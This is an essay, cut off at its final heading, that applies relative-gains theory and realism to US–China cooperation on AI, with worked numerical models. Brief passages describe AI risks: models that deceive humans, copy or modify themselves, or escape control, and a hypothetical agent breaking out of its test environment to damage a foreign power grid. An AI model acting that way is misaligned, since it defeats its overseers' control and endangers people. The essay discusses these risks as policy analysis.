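# Relative gains, offensive realism and the case against US–China cooperation on AI

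## Realism, institutionalism and the kinds of AI cooperation under discussion

The relative-gains argument and offensive realism are two explanations in international relations of why powerful states often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would leave each of them better off. According to the relative-gains argument, a government will turn down a good deal if its rival would gain more from it. According to offensive realism, great powers can never be sure what their rivals intend, so they gather as much power as they safely can and try to stop others from dominating a region. Both arguments imply that the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, will cooperate little on making AI safe and even less on slowing it down.

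### Anarchy, self-help and the two schools

Both arguments start from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a government whose treaty partner cheats has only its own resources and whatever friends it can find. Realists call this condition self-help, because each state has to see to its own survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces the idea back to Thucydides, who thought that the growth of Athenian power had frightened Sparta into war, and to Thomas Hobbes, whose "state of nature" is a condition in which people without a government live in constant fear of one another. Hobbes's individuals escape by submitting to a sovereign, but states have no sovereign to submit to.

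Kenneth Waltz set out structural realism, the modern form of the theory, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced conflict to a human lust for power. Waltz left human nature out and, borrowing from microeconomics, compared states to firms in a market, which all want to survive and differ mainly in strength. In his theory, anarchy is constant but the distribution of power changes. John Mearsheimer summarises Waltz in *Reckless States and Realism* as arguing that anarchy and the wish to survive make states care a great deal about their place in the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. States also find it hard to cooperate, because each is uncertain what others intend and fears that working together will benefit its partner more and leave it dependent. Waltz meant the theory to explain why very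 different governments behave alike over long periods, and did not claim that it could account for particular foreign policies. On its own, it therefore cannot predict whether Washington and Beijing will sign a given agreement on AI.

Institutionalists accept several realist premises. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to an attack by Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) agree that states are self-interested, that no higher authority can enforce agreements, and that states will cooperate only where they have significant interests in common. They argue that rules and organisations help governments to reach gains they would otherwise miss. Institutions can supply information, make deals easier to negotiate, make promises more believable, give the parties an obvious outcome to settle on, and help each side to reciprocate cooperation. Information is the most important of these.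 Realists hold that a state in doubt about a rival must assume the worst, which is expensive, but a state with better information can make less pessimistic assumptions. Keohane and Martin apply this argument to military matters as well as to trade.

Realists and institutionalists disagree about less than their labels suggest, and NATO is a fair example of where they differ. Mearsheimer credited the stability of cold-war Europe to the balance between two superpowers, and regarded the alliance as little more than that balance in institutional form. Keohane and Martin answer that, for any given distribution of power and interests, it still matters whether the institution exists. The political scientist Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, accepts their list of what institutions do but objects that a realist could have written it, and that it explains success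 and failure about as poorly as "anarchy" does.

### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose two bakeries on the same street agree to share a flour delivery. The first saves 100 euros a month and the second saves 300. The first bakery's absolute gain, what it gets compared with having no agreement, is 100. Its relative gain, what it gets compared with its partner, is minus 200. If the bakeries were in different towns, the owner would sign and think no more about it. On the same street the neighbour might spend the extra 200 on cutting prices until the first bakery had to close, and then turning down 100 euros a month could be perfectly sensible. (The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this worry into a formula, with a coefficient for how heavily a state weighs the gap.)

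Teachers often present the two schools as disagreeing over whether states pursue absolute gains, as institutionalists hold, or relative gains, as realists hold. They usually illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Miller's version, each loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 15, but would have lost only 3 if both had cooperated every time.

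The difference of 12 illustrates the institutionalist's case. But the example does not capture the realist's worry, because the players start every round in equal positions. Among real states, one may get far enough ahead to eliminate the other, which would end the game.

Miller instead pictures two states dividing a dollar. Every cent one state gets is a cent the other does not, so all gains are relative, and any goodwill that follows is a later benefit. Miller's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed the existing line and produced some goodwill but left India with less than it wanted. Drawing on the theorist Robert Powell, Miller also argues that how much a state minds a rival's gain depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, so a theory has to explain the degree of concern rather than assume it.

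Dividing a dollar between two players is a good model of how the United States and China compete for some things, such as the lead in AI, but it doesn't fit cases where both countries could lose everything at stake.

### Risks the two states might share

Loss of control is the gravest of three dangers often cited as grounds for a common interest. It would mean that advanced AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries about this and similar dangers. In China, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. In the United States, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a Senate committee in 2023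 that loss of control could arrive "in as little as a few years".

A second danger is misuse by terrorists, criminals or other states. As the United States and China advance, copying their work gets easier. The policy researchers Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, give the example of someone who adapts a language model to biochemistry, uses it to design a new pathogen and releases it. They think that no one can rule this out altogether, but that the two countries would guard against it better together.

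The last is an accident, or an incident that one side misreads during a crisis. For example, an AI agent that an American company is testing might break out of its test environment and damage a Chinese power grid while the two navies are facing each other near Taiwan, and Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack. Brundage and Werner are thinking of the Cuban missile crisis and the "hotlines" that Washington and Moscow set up to avoid escalating by mistake. They also describe a slower version of the same danger. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI threatened the Communist Party's hold on power, they might cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

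Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that serious people in both countries hold such views, but not how many do or how much they influence policy. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is stronger evidence of common interest, because both governments signed it and it covers both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. But the two governments mean different things by "safety". The same Chinese committee counts text that incites subversion of state power, or that violates core socialist values, among the main security risks of AI, and no American negotiator would treat that as a shared danger. Brundage and Werner draw the division differently. They argue that the two countries' interests coincide at the extremes, above all in the survival of humanity, and diverge in the wide range between them, where the question is who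 ends up with more power.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Proposals for cooperation on AI range from a phone line between governments to a ban, and they differ greatly in what a government would have to give up.

The least demanding form of cooperation is for the two states to warn each other of incidents. A government that learns that a model has escaped its developer's control, or has caused damage abroad, tells the other side what happened and that it was not deliberate. Neither state has to change what it builds or allow inspections. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

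Exchanging safety research goes further because it transfers knowledge, which could include methods for detecting deception in a model or lessons from a failure. Brundage and Werner want the United States to share such lessons "where appropriate". They add this qualification because, as they concede, safety and capability are "deeply intertwined" in practice. A technique that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful, including to an army. This problem is called capability spillover, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from sharing safety knowledge.

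Another form of cooperation is agreed testing before release, in which each state would require its developers to check new models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that failed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, proposed in 2023 that developers of the most advanced models should satisfy regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their systems will not cross certain "red lines". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, from the same year, calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk. National regulators could do all the testing without foreign observers. Each side would then have to trust that the other's regulators were strict, and a state that tested leniently could get its models to market first.

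Limiting development is the most demanding form of cooperation. The two states would cap the size or speed of their AI projects, or stop some of them, and so give up abilities that each might otherwise have had. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also urged Washington to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported, and China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A limit is also of little use if one side can break it undetected. Brundage and Werner expect verification to mean tracking the use of computing power, and suggest modelling it on the Joint Verification Experiment,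 in which the Cold War superpowers worked out how to check compliance with nuclear treaties.

An objection to one kind of cooperation may not apply to another. Someone who fears that a cap on development would let China catch up has a serious argument against caps, but a warning that a model is out of control gives no one a lead. Capability spillover is a reason to be careful about sharing research, but it has little to do with a hotline. Similarly, a hotline that worked well for ten years would be weak evidence that the two governments could keep to a limit on development.

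### The rivalry at the end of 2026

The best American AI models outperform the best Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, a state-run newspaper with an interest in the result, gave a figure of about 3%. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could drop as much as nine months behind because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

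These figures can all be right, since a gap in test scores and a gap in time are different quantities. Neither measures how much of China's strength is its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China gets from domestic chips, talent and data from what it draws from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They argue that the important question when considering a slowdown is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

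American companies have the advantage in advanced chips and data centres, while Chinese companies offer cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. ABC News reported in September that these models were becoming more popular, even among American firms. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more American open models to counter them.

Both governments treat AI as a source of power because it is a general-purpose technology with military uses. An advance that raises productivity may also improve weapons, intelligence work or influence abroad. President Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulating it could let China overtake the United States. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. Beijing replies that Washington wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.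 Trump and Xi Jinping were warm towards each other in public when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

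## The relative-gains argument, premise by premise

The modern form of the argument begins with a few sentences on page 105 of Waltz's *Theory of International Politics*. Waltz writes that when insecure states see a chance to cooperate for mutual gain, each must ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both would gain. If the split is two to one, for example, the state with the larger share may use the difference to carry out a policy "intended to damage or destroy the other". In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco built a general case against the institutionalists on this passage.

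### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. No authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements (anarchy).
2. A state puts its own survival ahead of its other goals.
3. A state cannot be sure what its partner will want in the future, even if the partner is friendly now.
4. The partner can turn a larger gain into military or bargaining power and use it against the state (conversion).
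5. A proposed agreement would benefit both states, but the partner would gain more.
6. For this state, the danger from the partner's larger gain outweighs its own gain.

Conclusion: the state turns the agreement down, even though its absolute gain would have been positive.

Waltz puts survival first because, he argues, a state can safely pursue other goals, such as profit or tranquillity, only once its survival is assured. The argument does not require either state to be hostile, since the future is uncertain. Waltz thought the obstacle to cooperation might have nothing to do with either state's character or current aims. Two governments on excellent terms could still hesitate over a thirty-year agreement, since its benefits would outlast both of them and their successors might get on badly.

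But states sign unequal agreements all the time, even though anarchy and uncertainty are present in every case. The argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, which Waltz's passage does not supply. He writes that insecure states must ask who will gain more, and that the winner *may* use the difference to do harm. A government could expect the other side to gain more and still sign, because its own gain was worth more to it than the added danger. Justifying a refusal therefore requires weighing the gain against the danger.

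### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote that comparison down as a formula for how much an agreement is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its partner's, both compared with having no agreement. The term in brackets is the gap between them. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is the weight the state gives that gap. Grieco assumed it is always greater than zero, even between allies. If k were zero, the state would care only about its absolute gain.

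Having no agreement counts as zero, so the state accepts if U is positive. That means V must be greater than k(W − V). When W exceeds V, the gap is a positive number, and dividing both sides by it gives the condition for accepting:

k < V / (W − V)

Take Waltz's two-to-one split from the point of view of the state with the smaller share. It gains 1 and its partner gains 2, so the limit is 1 / (2 − 1), which is 1. A state with a k of exactly 1 would be indifferent, and one with a higher k would refuse. Now suppose that the state gains 25 and its partner 60. The gap is 35 and the limit is 25/35, or about 0.71. At a k of 0.7 the agreement is worth 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, and the state just accepts. At 0.8 it is worth 25 − 28 = −3, and the state refuses. (The first of the two bakeries, which would save 100 euros a month while its neighbour saved 300, should turn down the shared delivery once its k exceeds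 0.5.)

Rearranging the condition shows that a state will accept a lopsided agreement as long as W/V is less than (1 + k)/k.

| Sensitivity coefficient (k) | Partner's gain, per unit of the state's own, at which the state starts to refuse |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

Under this premise, only the ratio of the two states' gains matters. A state that refuses a deal giving it 1 and its rival 2 must also refuse one giving it 1,000 and its rival 2,000, even though the larger deal might transform its economy. That is a strong assumption, and it is hard to believe of a poor country or one in serious danger.

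Grieco compares k to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which represents one state's fear of another. The higher that coefficient, the more strongly a state believes that it must match every increase in the other's weapons. So k also measures fear, which nobody can observe directly. This creates a risk of circularity, because a realist can explain any refusal of an unequal agreement by saying that k was high, and any acceptance by saying that it was low. The formula still has some content, because each decision limits the possible values of k. A state that accepts 25 against 60 must have a k below 0.71, so it should also accept 1 against 2 from the same partner in similar circumstances. But predicting the first decision requires an independent estimate of k.

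The partner can also make an agreement acceptable by transferring part of its gain. A state with a k of 1 would refuse an agreement that gave it 25 and its partner 60, since the agreement is worth −10 to it. If the partner hands over 4 units, the gains become 29 and 56, the gap shrinks to 27, and the agreement is worth 2. Each unit transferred narrows the gap by two, because it raises one side's gain and lowers the other's. Grieco gives several examples of such side-payments. Sweden offered to put up most of the money for a Nordic development bank, much of it for Norwegian industrial projects, which helped attract Norway to a proposed Nordic economic union in 1968–70. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to bring them into the European Monetary System. A realist can therefore expect hard bargaining over the split where a cruder version of the theory would predict no agreement.

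### Lieshout's objections

Grieco also stated the argument in words, as a rule stricter than the formula. A state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are making "relatively greater gains", however large the absolute gain it gives up. The Dutch political scientist Robert Lieshout examined both versions in *Neo-institutional realism* (1992). He accepted the basic tenets of realism but argued that Grieco was too pessimistic about cooperation.

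One of his objections is that Grieco neglects how bad the status quo may be. If a state is certain to be destroyed by an enemy unless it joins an alliance, it will join even if its ally will gain far more, though it may hate the terms. Lieshout makes the same point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Swerving while the other driver keeps going is humiliating, but it is better than a crash. Grieco also neglects the opposite case, in which a state expects to gain more than its partner but still refuses to cooperate because it prefers the status quo.

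For example, suppose an agreement would leave one state 10 better off than it is today and another 40 better off. Measured from today, the first state should refuse if its k is above 10/30, or about 0.33. Now suppose that without the agreement, a disaster would leave each state 50 worse off than it is today. Measured from that outcome, the gains are 60 and 90, and the limit on k rises to 60/30, or 2, so the first state could be six times as sensitive to the gap and still sign the same agreement.

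So the objection is serious for anyone who measures gains from the present day. It is weaker against the formula if V and W are properly defined, as they are above, as gains compared with what would happen without the agreement. Even then, the alliance case is awkward because, with a large enough gap, the formula implies that a state would choose certain destruction over an ally's enrichment. That makes no sense if the state worried about the gap in order to survive.

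Lieshout also objects that the formula permits agreements that the verbal rule forbids. In his example of 25 against 60, the rule requires the state to refuse because its partner gains 35 more, but the formula, with a k of 0.7, has it accept. The mismatch is worse when the gap is small. A state offered 10 against 11 would need a k above 10 to refuse. Grieco introduced k to show that cooperation is harder than institutionalists think, but Lieshout points out that it makes cooperation easier than the rule does. He concludes that the formula does not adequately describe how realists understand a state's interests.

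One could just as well keep the formula and drop the rule. As k rises, the ratio that a state will tolerate falls towards one to one, but it gets there only if k is infinite. The rule therefore describes a state that gives its own gain no weight, and none of the premises requires that. Lieshout's replacement for the formula gives a weight of λ (between 0 and 1) to the state's own gain and 1 − λ to the gap. Apart from his treatment of probability and future payoffs, this is Grieco's formula with k equal to (1 − λ)/λ. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a k of 1, and a λ of 0 corresponds to the rule. The important difference is that Lieshout always compares the result with what would happen if the state did not cooperate. Even a state that cared only about the gap would sign an agreement if the gap would be worse without one.

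Grieco himself seems to have moved in this direction. In his 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, as Lieshout notes, he wrote of gaps that "substantially favor partners", and accepted that k might not be above zero between allies facing "clear, immediate threats". The remaining claim is weaker than the rule but still useful. A partner's larger gain counts against an agreement, and a state that is fearful enough may reject one that would have benefited both. The political scientists Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal modelled when this fear should matter. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco answered that Snidal had assumed the problem away and that Powell had left out some of its causes.

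Only one side can have a valid relative-gains objection to an agreement, because a gap in gains puts only one of the two states at a disadvantage. But governments act on what they believe, and each may believe the other would gain more. For instance, Washington could see a pause in training large AI models as a chance for China to catch up, while Beijing could see it as a way to freeze the American lead. Both might then refuse on relative-gains grounds.

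### Cheating, envy and zero-sum conflict

The worry about relative gains is different from the fear that a partner will cheat, though people often confuse them. Both come from anarchy, but they call for different remedies. The usual remedy for cheating is the threat of retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon gives an example in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Two states that both benefit from spy satellites can leave each other's alone because each implicitly threatens to shoot down the other's if it loses its own. For this to work, both must expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future, which theorists call a long "shadow of the future".

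Retaliation of this sort does not address the worry about relative gains. Even if both states keep every promise, the partner that gains more still gets stronger, and it does so by complying. A long future may make this worse, since it gives that partner more time to use what it has gained. Similarly, with perfect inspections, each side would know whether the other was respecting a cap on AI development, but a government that expected to lose its lead through its own compliance would not be reassured. Fear of cheating can also add to the worry about relative gains, because a state that suspects its partner of cheating should expect a smaller V and a larger W, so the agreement looks worse to it even if its k stays the same.

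Envy is harder to separate from concern for relative gains, partly because some of Grieco's colleagues thought realists meant envy or something like it. Oran Young took realists to believe that states are "status maximizers" trying to reach the highest possible rank. Joanne Gowa suggested that a state might display "negative altruism" and take satisfaction in the gap between its own payoff and another's. Grieco replied that some states may well be like this, but that all states fear that others will get ahead and grow stronger. He called states "defensive positionalists". On this view, a state that felt completely safe from its partner would have no reason to mind the partner's larger gain, whereas an envious state would still mind. Robert Keohane expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only when states pursue "positional goods" such as status, which would limit the problem to something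 close to envy and make it much less common.

Grieco's formula fits Gowa's description better than his own. When the state is ahead, W − V is negative, so the second term adds to U. Read literally, this means that a state would accept an agreement under which it lost 5 if its partner lost 20 and its own k was above one third, which sounds like spite. Counting the gap only when it favours the partner would fix this without changing any of the worked cases above. But a state may also want to be ahead because being ahead is safer, as Waltz thought. An outsider who saw a government accept a loss to weaken its rival could not easily tell whether it acted out of spite or for safety.

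In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side wins the other loses, so no agreement can leave both better off. The blog post *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* retells a story by Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* helped bring game theory into the study of international relations. A prominent political theorist told Schelling how much the book had helped his thinking. It turned out that before reading it, he had not understood that a conflict could be non-zero-sum.

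The relative-gains argument applies only to agreements that are not zero-sum, because there is nothing to turn down unless V and W are both positive. A high k does not reduce the joint gain. If both states have the same k, the gap between V and W lowers one state's U by as much as it raises the other's, so the two values of U still add up to V + W. An equal split is always acceptable to both states, however much they fear each other, but many benefits are hard to split equally or to compensate for afterwards.

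A purely zero-sum world has no joint gains for anarchy to destroy, so a realist who believes that anarchy makes states worse off cannot also believe that the world is purely zero-sum. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models one way anarchy does this. Two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and the losses come largely from the arming. Weapons bought for deterrence are expensive, which makes peace less attractive to the state that bought them, so its rival has to arm more heavily to deter it. If each side spends 10 on weapons and the balance between them does not change, both are 10 worse off and neither has gained on the other. An agreement not to spend the money would leave each of them 10 better off, and no value of k would make either refuse it, although either might still worry that the other would cheat.

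## When a rival's larger gain matters

Grieco's coefficient k represents how much a state minds its partner's larger gain, but not why one state might mind more than another. In 1991 two American political scientists each proposed a reason. Robert Powell argued that a partner's larger gain is dangerous when the partner would lose little enough in a war to use that gain in an attack. Duncan Snidal argued that a gap matters most between two rivals and less when there are many competitors.

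### Powell's model

Scholars had usually attributed the dispute between realists and institutionalists to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, kept states' preferences the same and changed the constraints they face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this to how economists treat firms. A monopolist and a firm with a hundred competitors behave very differently, but economists assume that both maximise profit and explain the difference by the market. Similarly, each of Powell's two states cares only about how much it ends up with, not about how much the other gets.

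In the game, two states first decide whether to cooperate, which would make both richer but perhaps not equally. Then either may attack. War is costly, and a state's chance of winning depends on how strong the earlier gains have made it relative to the other. Each state can foresee all this, so solving the game means working backwards, first determining whether the state that gained more would attack and then, if it would, whether the other would have agreed to cooperate.

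Suppose two states have 100 units of resources each, and an agreement would raise one to 110 and the other to 120. If they then fight, the winner takes all 230, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The stronger state has about a 52% chance of winning (120/230), so it can expect an average of 120 from a war, before subtracting the cost of fighting. It already has 120, so it gains nothing by attacking, and the weaker state can safely accept the smaller gain of 10.

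Powell (1996) argues that the danger of war depends on the gap between what each state has and what it could expect to get by force. When the gap is small, a state would lose more by fighting than it would gain.

Now suppose that small advantages count for much more in battle, so that the odds of winning are the ratio of resources raised to the tenth power. The ratio is 120 to 110, or about 1.09, which makes the odds about 2.39 to 1. The stronger state therefore wins about 70% of the time and can expect about 162 from a war, again before costs. That is about 42 more than it has, so it gains by attacking whenever war would cost it less than that.

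| Power to which the resource ratio is raised | Stronger state's chance of winning | Attack pays if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | 5 |
| 5 | 61% | 20 |
| 10 | 70% | 42 |

If each side would lose 20 by fighting, the weaker state can expect to end up with 68 − 20 = 48 after the stronger one attacks. Without the agreement, both would stay at 100, with even odds and no reason to fight. So the weaker state should refuse the gain of 10, even though it cares only about its own total. If each side would lose 50 by fighting, neither would attack and the weaker state should sign.

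A small enough gap would also be harmless. If the agreement led to 110 and 112, attacking would be worthwhile only if the losses from war were below about 9, so with losses of 20 the weaker state could sign. States would therefore not turn down every agreement that favours their partner.

Grieco's formula can describe both decisions. When war costs 20, the weaker state in the example behaves as if its k were above 1, the limit for accepting a two-to-one split. When war costs 50, it behaves as if k were zero. This is why Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, suggests reading Grieco's formula as a "reduced form", a shorthand for the results of a fuller model. He adds that a separate term for relative gains may be right for one model but not for all of them. Reading the formula this way also eases the worry about circularity, because an analyst can try to estimate the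 cost of war and the effect of resources on the odds before a state makes its decision.

The weaker state would end up worse off if it signed and then paid the stronger state not to attack. With a war cost of 20, the stronger state can expect 142 from fighting, so it would need a payment of at least 22 to keep the peace. That would leave the weaker state with 88, less than the 100 it started with. Paying also makes the next demand larger, because at 142 against 88 the stronger state's chance of winning is about 99%. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models this kind of problem with territory, where land gained today can improve a state's military odds tomorrow. War becomes possible in his model if the odds jump when land changes hands, rather than shifting gradually.

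### Arming instead of refusing

The weaker state can also take its gain and spend some of it on defence. James Morrow (1997) pointed this out in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* and concluded that concern about relative gains should not block trade even between rivals. A state that doesn't have to spend its whole gain on defence is still better off with trade.

Suppose, in the example above, that the odds depend on weapons rather than total wealth, and that the stronger state spends a quarter of its gain of 20 on weapons. The weaker state can match that by spending 5 of its gain of 10, which leaves it with 105. The agreement would leave it worse off only if its rival spent more than half of the gain on weapons. If the rival spent only a tenth, its gain would have to be more than ten times the weaker state's for the weaker state to lose. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*,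 a teaching page, similarly explains that states can spend the surplus from trade on schools and parks or on military technology, and that the states that would prefer no trade are those facing "extremely disadvantageous" terms.

Morrow's argument is strong for ordinary trade because countries can easily turn money into defence, at least over a few years. It is weaker where the gain is itself a military capability, or where the other side cannot buy a way to offset it. If an agreement gave one country a better method for breaking into computer networks, its rival might have enough money to respond but nothing to buy that would close the gap in time. Export controls on chips are meant to put China in roughly that position.

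### Snidal's model

Powell's game has two players. With more than two, falling behind a partner may still mean getting ahead of everyone else.

A state might care only about its relative position, measured by comparing its own gain with the average gain of all the other states. Suppose a partner offers it an agreement worth 10 to the state, 20 to the partner and nothing to anyone else. (These numbers are invented too.) If there are no other states, signing would leave it 10 behind, so it refuses. If there is a third state, the average gain of the others is 10, so the agreement leaves its position unchanged. With five states in total the average falls to 5, and with eleven it falls to 2, so the state should be keen to sign. An outsider in the five-state world gains nothing while the others gain 7.5 on average, so it has a reason to look for an agreement of its own.

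Snidal accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, and that it gives realists a good reason to think of anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But his central result is that the effect is much smaller if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. For example, two navies choosing a radio frequency for distress calls have little to gain by defecting. The effect shrinks further when there are more than two competitors.

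The result in the example depends heavily on the averaging, though. Suppose the state directs 80% of its worry at the partner and 20% at states that gain nothing. The others' weighted gain is then 16, and the state refuses whether the world contains five other states or two hundred. When the partner would gain twice as much as the state, the state accepts only if less than half of its worry is about that partner. So the number of states matters less than how evenly the danger is spread among them.

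### The 1993 exchange and Fearon's model

In 1993 Grieco argued that Snidal had assumed the problem away and that Powell had left out some of its causes, though he called Powell's model constructive. As Grieco and colleagues set out the exchange, Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about numbers does not depend on the assumptions Grieco questioned. Powell replied by discussing what researchers can learn by varying their assumptions about preferences or about constraints. Both said they wanted a theory that built on realism and institutionalism together.

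Snidal's extra proof matters less for a case like the United States and China than it may seem to. Grieco could grant that relative gains matter less when a state has many similar rivals, and still say that this doesn't hold for a state with one great rival. Grieco's objection to Powell has more force here, because a government may fear a rival's larger gain without expecting a war, if it thinks the rival will use its new strength to get its way.

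Fearon built that possibility into his 2018 model. In it, arms help a state deter attack or take territory, but they also influence how the two states settle a range of disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, up to a point that Fearon calls the "war constraint". Roughly, if both disarmed too far, one could profit by building up its forces and attacking. The constraint depends on the states' own arming, because the cost of arming makes peace less attractive. This differs from the usual account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. In that account, the problem arises between states that are content with their borders but can't be sure that the other is.

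Suppose the two states with 110 and 120 would each lose 200 in a war, so neither would ever attack. They also have a dispute worth 30, which they settle in proportion to their odds of winning a war. Before the agreement, each would get 15. Afterwards, the odds are 70 to 30, so the weaker state gets about 9. It loses 6 in the dispute but gains 10 from the agreement, so it still signs. If the dispute were worth 60, it would lose about 12 and should refuse.

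A realist can therefore accept that war between nuclear powers is unthinkable and still keep much of the argument. The realist then needs a dispute with high enough stakes and an outcome that military strength would affect. The dispute between Washington and Beijing over Taiwan is at least one candidate.

### Can an AI lead become decisive military power?

For Powell's condition to hold between the United States and China, a lead in AI would have to make an attack worthwhile. Better odds of winning are unlikely to be enough. In the example, even a state certain to win could gain at most 110, the whole of its rival's resources, and it would lose far more than it could plausibly gain if its rival retaliated with nuclear weapons. If that loss were 1,000 in the same units, an attacker with a 70% chance of winning would need to be about 96% sure of preventing retaliation, and one certain of victory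 would still need to be 89% sure. The lead must therefore reduce what the attacker would lose in a war by removing the other side's ability to strike back.

In its December 2025 annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025) argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* that AI is unlikely to make such forces vulnerable. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost every submarine and mobile missile at about the same time, paralyse the system that gives the order to fire, or shoot down whatever was left. It would need great confidence in a plan it could not rehearse against the real target, while the defender was taking countermeasures.

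Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the opposite possibility more seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work might find a way around nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it got that far. Nobody has tested this argument, since no such system existed when they wrote. Powell's condition is most likely to be met in the case they describe, where a sudden jump in ability is one that the other side cannot copy or counter in time. A rival that feared such a jump might act before it knew whether the fear was justified.

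Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, gives some support to each side. Ukraine's security service said it had hidden 117 drones in trucks inside Russia and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. It said AI assisted some of the drones when they lost contact with their pilots. The attack showed that cheap drones could reach part of the world's largest nuclear arsenal. But it took about a year and a half to prepare, did not target Russia's submarines or land-based missiles, and did not end Russia's ability to retaliate. Its success also depended more on smuggling than on any lead in AI, and Ukraine was much weaker than Russia.

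The evidence is stronger for uses that fall short of war. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, breaking into a few of them, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. A tool that cuts the labour of espionage this much could add to a state's bargaining power over time, which is closer to Fearon's model than to Powell's, but it is less clear which state would gain. The attackers were working for China and used an American model, so the American lead in AI had been useful to China.

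To gain a military advantage from a lead in AI, a country also has to get the technology into its armed forces. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organisations adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities improve, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The Pentagon has tried to shorten the delay. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which offered commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff, and in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the latest models be ready for military use within 30 days of public release. The order shows that the Pentagon wants faster adoption, but it is rather poor evidence that this will happen. Giving staff a chatbot is also much easier than redesigning weapons, training or the way commanders make decisions.

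The following month the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose model it was already using on classified networks, because the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The American government can't automatically make use of a lead held by American companies, and Chinese leaders may find it easier to get what they want from their own firms.

Such delays matter because the American lead may be short. If Chinese models were nine months behind, as one forecaster feared in November 2026, but the American armed forces took a year longer than the Chinese to deploy a new model, China would be first to field a model of the same capability. The lead would matter much more if AI were speeding up AI research, because nine months might then bring several years' worth of progress at the old rate.

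On this evidence, Powell's condition does not seem to hold between the two countries today. Retaliation would do too much damage, and no one has shown that a lead in AI can prevent it. The claim that a lead brings bargaining power is easier to defend, but it justifies a more limited objection to cooperation. If it is true, the weaker side should weigh what it gains from an agreement against what it might lose in particular disputes.

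### Is AI a contest between two states?

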